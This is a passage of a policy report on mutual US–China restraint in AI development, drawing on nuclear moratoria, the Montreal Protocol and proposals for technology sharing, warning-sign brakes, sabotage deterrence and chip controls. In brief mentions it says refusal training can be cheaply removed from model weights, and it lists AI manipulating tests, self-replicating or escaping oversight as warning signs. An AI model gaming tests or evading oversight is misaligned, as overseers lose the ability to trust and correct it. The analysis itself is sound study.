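| **Oversight by Congress** | A president finds it harder to attack alone | An AI attack might fall outside the legal definitions |
| **Escrow** | A third party holds assets that the United States loses if it attacks | The United States could wait for their return or take them back by force |
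| **Active shields** | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might fool the sensors |
| **Automatic degradation** | An American first strike disables key American systems | An enemy might forge the evidence that triggers it |

Legal limits on AI weapons raise practical problems. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no troops and be over in hours. Tighter rules for secret weapons programmes could backfire, since announcing a special rule for weapons derived from AI might suggest that the United States was about to have some.

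Escrow comes closest to a costly signal that a rival could see. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement doesn't require a date for returning them, but they would have to be valuable enough to affect a decision about world domination, and the host would have to be willing to defy a very powerful country.

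The most ambitious measures would make trampling impossible instead of only deterring it. For example, every American AI system might refuse to take part. But the rival would have to believe that no secret system existed, and that no obedient system would help build a successor without that restriction. Locking the refusal into all later systems might also leave people unable to correct a bad rule. Patell and Guest don't claim any one measure would be enough. They suggest combining several, and concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic ones today.

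### Restraint that a rival can see

A state that dismantles a nuclear shell needs a factory and time to replace it. An AI model is easier to restore, because a developer that promises to delete it can keep a copy on a few drives. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A government could therefore remove an announced limit without building or moving anything.

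A pause in training is also easy to reverse as long as the chips and staff remain. Kennedy's complaint about idle laboratories applies less to AI, because researchers and chips can do other useful work during a pause. This makes a pause safer for the country that takes it but less convincing to its rival, which knows how quickly it could end. The pausing country does lose time, but only if the pause is genuine.

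If one state limited its AI work first, its rival would have trouble telling whether it had kept to the limit. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can collect, but satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are computing. Inspectors could learn more, but unilateral restraint appeals to governments mainly when they can't agree on inspections.

Kennedy's pledge suggests that a government moving first should choose a narrow activity that others can observe. It could promise that its companies would not publish the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills. Other countries would notice a release at once, although they wouldn't know which models the companies had built or how the army used them. Moving chips abroad would also be visible, and it would take longer to undo. Such steps wouldn't stop a race, but a rival could tell whether they had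 been taken.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 might help a government explain such a step. Lonergan reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent described the channel's purpose as moving from "opaque to more transparency". Osgood's scheme depends on announcements, and a regular channel would make it harder for a rival to miss an announcement or mistake it for a trick.

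### Whether the leader should begin

A country that is ahead can give something up and still feel safe. The United States had the larger and more advanced nuclear arsenal in 1963 and was much stronger overall in 1991, and the Soviet Union replied quickly to its steps both times. The Soviet Union was behind when it moved first in March 1958, having carried out 49 nuclear tests by the end of 1957 compared with 117 by the United States. The United States eventually joined the testing moratorium but remained suspicious. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially since the replies had other causes.

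The American lead in AI may be too short for a long pause. The United States could more safely limit how it uses AI, or open some of its work to outsiders, since neither would slow its research much. China may also most fear what the United States would do with a decisive lead, and only the United States can offer reassurance about that.

A follower's restraint is easier to dismiss. Some Americans already suspect that China's calls for limits on everyone are meant to slow the leader. They have another reason for doubt in China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan notes calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China would be more persuasive if it limited its own programme, because that would leave it further behind. But Beijing would have to choose a step that Washington couldn't explain as self-interest. If it stopped its companies from publishing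 their best models, for example, American officials might conclude that it only wanted to keep the technology for itself.

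## How rivals have changed what restraint costs

Inspections and reassuring gestures help when a government would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. They help much less when a government expects to gain by racing against a restrained rival. Other states can still change that government's incentives by reducing the burden of restraint or increasing the burden of racing. The 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals did both, and several proposals for AI try to do one or the other.

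### A rule that competitors might escape

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs were cheap, did not burn and were barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

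The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the European Community, home to several large producers, had done much less. American producers had therefore already been subject to a rule that did not bind their foreign competitors. By the mid-1980s a lawsuit had made further American rules likely. In 1986 the producers' trade association backed international limits, which would apply to foreign competitors too.

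DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and without regulation customers had no reason to pay extra. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created the demand. A limit on CFCs could therefore make the substitutes profitable. DuPont could also afford the change, since CFCs were only about 2% of its sales.

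In 1987 the main candidates to replace CFCs still needed years of toxicity tests and new factories, although some accounts say DuPont backed the treaty because it had substitutes ready to sell. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman turned down three senators who had asked the company to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after a panel of scientists found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to phase out CFCs.

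### How the treaty made joining pay

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) started modestly, requiring richer countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20% by 1993–94 and halve it by 1998–99.

The treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without losing its market to competitors. The United States did so in April 1988. Britain, West Germany, Italy and several other members of the European Community ratified together on 16 December, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. A country gained little by waiting, because latecomers immediately had to meet all the obligations that already applied to the first members.

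Staying out also meant losing trade. Within a year, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. They were then to ban imports from non-members of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs, and to consider banning imports of products made with CFCs, such as circuit boards. The treaty limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a member made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member, its consumption now counted as 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the sale used up part of its own allowance. A non-member could avoid the import bans by keeping to the treaty's limits and reporting its data.

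These bans hurt non-members more as membership grew. Suppose that staying out saves a country's manufacturers $100 million a year, and that losing every foreign market would reduce their profits by $240 million. If members make up 30% of those markets, staying out costs $72 million, so it is still worthwhile. If they make up two-thirds, it costs $160 million, and the country does better by joining. The ratification threshold helped the bans work by ensuring that membership would be large from the start.

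Poorer countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years. Even so, China and India stayed out at first because both expected demand for refrigerators to grow. In London in 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists technology transfer as another benefit for poorer countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, though the trade bans were also tightening.

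Members then strengthened the limits faster than the original schedule had required.

| Meeting | What richer countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | Halve consumption by 1998–99 |
| **London, 1990** | End it by 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | End nearly all of it by 1996 |

The voting rules made this easier. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption could deepen the cuts for everyone. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program therefore applied much less once a country had joined, although adding new chemicals still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

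On the first day, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 70,000 in 2004, and poorer countries ended nearly all of their consumption by 2010. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 members agreed to cut those too.

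### Why refrigerants were easier than weapons

Cutting CFCs may not have been a dilemma for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and at about $3.6 trillion under the treaty. Estimates over so long a period are rough, but the costs would have to be more than 60 times higher to exceed the benefits of acting alone. A government considering limits on AI has no comparable assurance that acting alone would be worthwhile.

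Substitutes also did nearly the same job as CFCs, so nobody had to give up refrigeration. No obvious substitute would give an army what a more capable AI gives it without the danger. Money can compensate a country for a lost chemical market, but not easily for a war it expects to lose.

Cheating on CFCs brought limited gains, and scientists could detect it in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan allowed them to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Nobody's security had depended on catching the offenders quickly, but a secret AI programme would leave no trace in the air and might do its harm before anyone detected it.

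Trade bans also work better against companies than against armies, because a refrigerator maker shut out of foreign markets loses much of its income and an army has no customers. The treaty's methods might therefore work best on commercial AI. Countries could, for example, refuse to buy AI services from places that allowed dangerous training. But most of the money in AI is in the two countries that would have to accept the limits, so the rest of the world could not form a group as dominant as the one that formed in 1988.

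### Four ways to change the payoffs for AI

The proposals differ in whose costs they change and in how much trust they need.

| Proposal | Effect on restraint | Effect on racing | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threatened throttling** | Cheaper only if the deal offers a way out of second place | More expensive | China must believe that the pressure will end if it complies |
| **Shared technology** | Cheaper for the follower | The follower loses access | The follower must rely on the leader to keep sharing and to win gracefully |
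| **Warning signs and brakes** | Costs little until a sign appears | More expensive if cheats face penalties | Both must accept the same readings |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Unchanged | More expensive | Each must believe the other's threat and know what would trigger it |

### Pressure for a mutual slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a deal in which both countries slow down.

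A better offer and a stronger threat can partly replace each other. Suppose China values a continued race at 10 and a freeze that leaves it in second place at 7. Washington would have to impose a penalty of more than 3 on racing for China to prefer the freeze. If better terms gave China some prospect of equality and raised the value of the freeze to 9, a penalty just above 1 would be enough.

The most serious objection is that China can retaliate. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. A threat to restrict general trade would therefore be expensive to carry out, and Beijing might not believe it. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says that fear of disrupted trade has already reshaped American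 chip policy.

The threat could also make China more suspicious of the deal. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). He thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could be another form of containment. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips.

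The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favours combining pressure with dialogue, but doubts that China would agree to constraints on its AI development. It notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. Pressure can change Beijing's calculation if it refuses constraints because it has judged that racing is to its advantage, but if it refuses because it thinks safety is a pretext for containing China, pressure will seem to confirm that belief.

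To succeed, a threat must come with a promise. China would have to believe that Washington would lift the pressure once China slowed down and would not bring it back later with new demands.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a reward instead of a threat. In their model, two states make discoveries in ordinary AI until, at some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative" AI and ends the race. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. For each new discovery, the leader gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

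Suppose a leader has ten discoveries, a follower has eight, and each discovery is worth 0.9 per round. The states split the value of what both know, and the leader keeps the full value of what only it knows, so the leader earns 5.4 and the follower 3.6. When the leader makes an eleventh discovery, it would earn 6.3 by sharing nothing more and 5.85 by giving the follower a ninth. By sharing, the leader gives up 0.45 each round to keep the follower out of the race, and the follower gains the same amount without paying for research.

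Whether the leader and the follower both accept a deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a deal is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather not share. They call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When they reduce the assumed harm of losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader is unwilling to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

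The effect does not always hold. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out without any agreement, but a race happens however large the gap is if those discoveries are worth a lot.

Sharing technology can persuade a follower to stop racing when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays the follower to stop research but shares nothing, its lead keeps growing until it has no reason to go on paying. A follower that foresees this will resume racing shortly before the payments would stop. The leader foresees that in turn and stops paying earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat until the deal fails at the outset. Sharing technology can prevent this by keeping the follower close enough to threaten a return to the race.

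The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model's main historical case. The superpowers' first draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without, and won articles promising access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances explain part of this gap, and one historian, Dane Swango, denies that Washington intended a bargain. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb, although joining the treaty made them less likely to do so.

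The hardest condition to meet is that the follower must let the leader win. Salib assumes China won't do this, and Chinese models may be so close behind that Beijing still thinks it could win. The superpowers never made such a bargain with each other but offered it to countries well behind them, so it may suit third countries better than it suits China. The model also ends when transformative AI arrives, just when a follower would most need protection from the winner. Technology that improves a rival's hospitals may also improve its army, so sharing could alarm the leader's generals.

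Stafford and Trager find cases in which the bargain survives even though the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. Cheating isn't worthwhile for the follower if the prize is many rounds away and research is expensive or accident-prone. The incentive to cheat would grow as the prize came closer.

### Brakes before a danger point

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause if the signs appear before safeguards are ready. They would not have to agree on how fast AI should advance. Possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and disadvantageous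 enough that compliance makes sense.

This means each country gives up less at first, because neither has to slow down today. It also limits the subject to dangers both countries share, such as AI that replicates itself or escapes oversight, and leaves out censorship and military values.

A rule that halts AI development at a warning sign is hard to agree on when one country reaches the sign first. Suppose the rule applies when AI does half of a company's research, and an American company reaches 50% while its closest Chinese competitor is at 35%. If only the American company must stop, the Chinese one catches up, so the Americans have a strong reason to hide or reinterpret their figures. If both must stop, China has to stay in second place because of an American company's progress. A compromise could let the follower continue until it reached the same threshold, but the leader would then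 lose its lead.

Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force's lists of countries with weak controls suggest how a penalty might work without much trust. When it publishes them, banks elsewhere become more cautious about doing business with the listed countries, which costs those countries money. But China and the United States are much harder to isolate than most listed countries.

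Someone would also have to measure the signs. Anton Leicht points out that the AI industry has not yet agreed whether a "paced" developer limits its models' capabilities, its computing power or the share of resources it spends on new systems. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could spread warnings, but it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

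Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every power knows this, none should start such a project. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly exists. To make it safer, they suggest that governments build data centres away from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

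The threat raises the cost of racing and does not depend on anyone's good intentions. It does depend on the chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 300 more than mutual restraint, and a ruined project costs 100. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth

300(1 − s) − 100s = 300 − 400s,

so the threat deters only if s is above 75%.

The saboteur must also be willing to act. If it would lose 300 from the rival's victory and 5,000 from a war, sabotage that works 75% of the time prevents an expected loss of 225. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a war is below 4.5%. If the rival disperses and guards its chips until sabotage works only half the time, racing is worth 100 to the rival and the threat no longer deters it.

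The threat of sabotage could worsen the security dilemma. Guards, backup sites and secrecy protect a project whether its owner is frightened or ambitious, so a rival can't tell which and may strike before the defences are finished. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem with missile defences and managed it for 30 years with a treaty that kept both sides vulnerable. Nobody has proposed a way for two governments to agree to leave their most valuable data centres exposed to each other.

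The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur would have to act before the danger arrived, on disputed evidence about how close a rival had come. A government might strike too early, attacking a country that had not attacked it, or too late to achieve anything. Patell and Guest warn that a preventive war with a country of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging for the United States, so they want Washington to reassure its rivals.

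### What chip controls have done so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence on whether economic pressure helps. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says these controls "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own chips. The Trump administration loosened the controls in 2025, when it licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips and agreed in December to allow more sales. The National Interest complained that the United States got little in return and that China did not want the chips. If so, access to them would be a poor bargaining tool.

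In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres and requires licences for five countries with a high risk of smuggling. It also estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies.

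| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell access through American cloud companies** | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Enforce tight controls** | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese output, tight controls leave the United States further ahead. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and others argue that controls speed up Chinese production. If they were entirely right, Chinese output would grow fast under tight controls and slowly under open sales, and the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold either way. Beijing wants self-reliance under both policies, so controls probably affect Chinese production less than that. Still, the advantage from tight controls is more certain in 2027 than in 2030, which suggests that any bargaining power they provide is best used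 early.

Supporters of tight controls say they also make American restraint possible. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic's position is that the United States can risk pacing its own development only if China slows in parallel. Controls reduce what the United States loses by holding back, and they don't require China's agreement. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, adds that Chinese-made machines for printing advanced circuits are not ready for production, and that American and allied servicing of equipment in China speeds the development of those machines. Withdrawing that service would be another way to put pressure on China.

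The export controls fit Beijing's view that Washington wants to hold China down. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that they strengthen the system they are meant to weaken, because Chinese companies short of resources have more reason to follow the government's priorities. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects the rivalry to a belief that the first to reach artificial general intelligence wins. A government that acts on this belief gives its rival reason to adopt it too. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* proposes that Washington tell Chinese leaders it does not mean to destabilise their authority, which might give them more room for caution.

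The controls have so far shown little about whether bargaining works, because Washington has not told China which limits on AI would end them. By contrast, any country outside the Montreal Protocol could read in its text what it had to do to escape the treaty's trade bans. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of selling access to the highest bidder. A government that sells access for money has less of it left to trade for restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the rivalry has not yet reached the level of secrecy and control of the nuclear arms race.

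Whether China buys chips or rents computing power also matters. Washington can't take back a chip once China has bought it, but it can cut off rented computing power within hours. Renting could therefore work like the shared technology in Stafford and Trager's model, with access continuing for as long as China kept to agreed limits. American cloud companies could also see how much computing each customer used. Beijing might refuse to depend on rented computing power for these same reasons.
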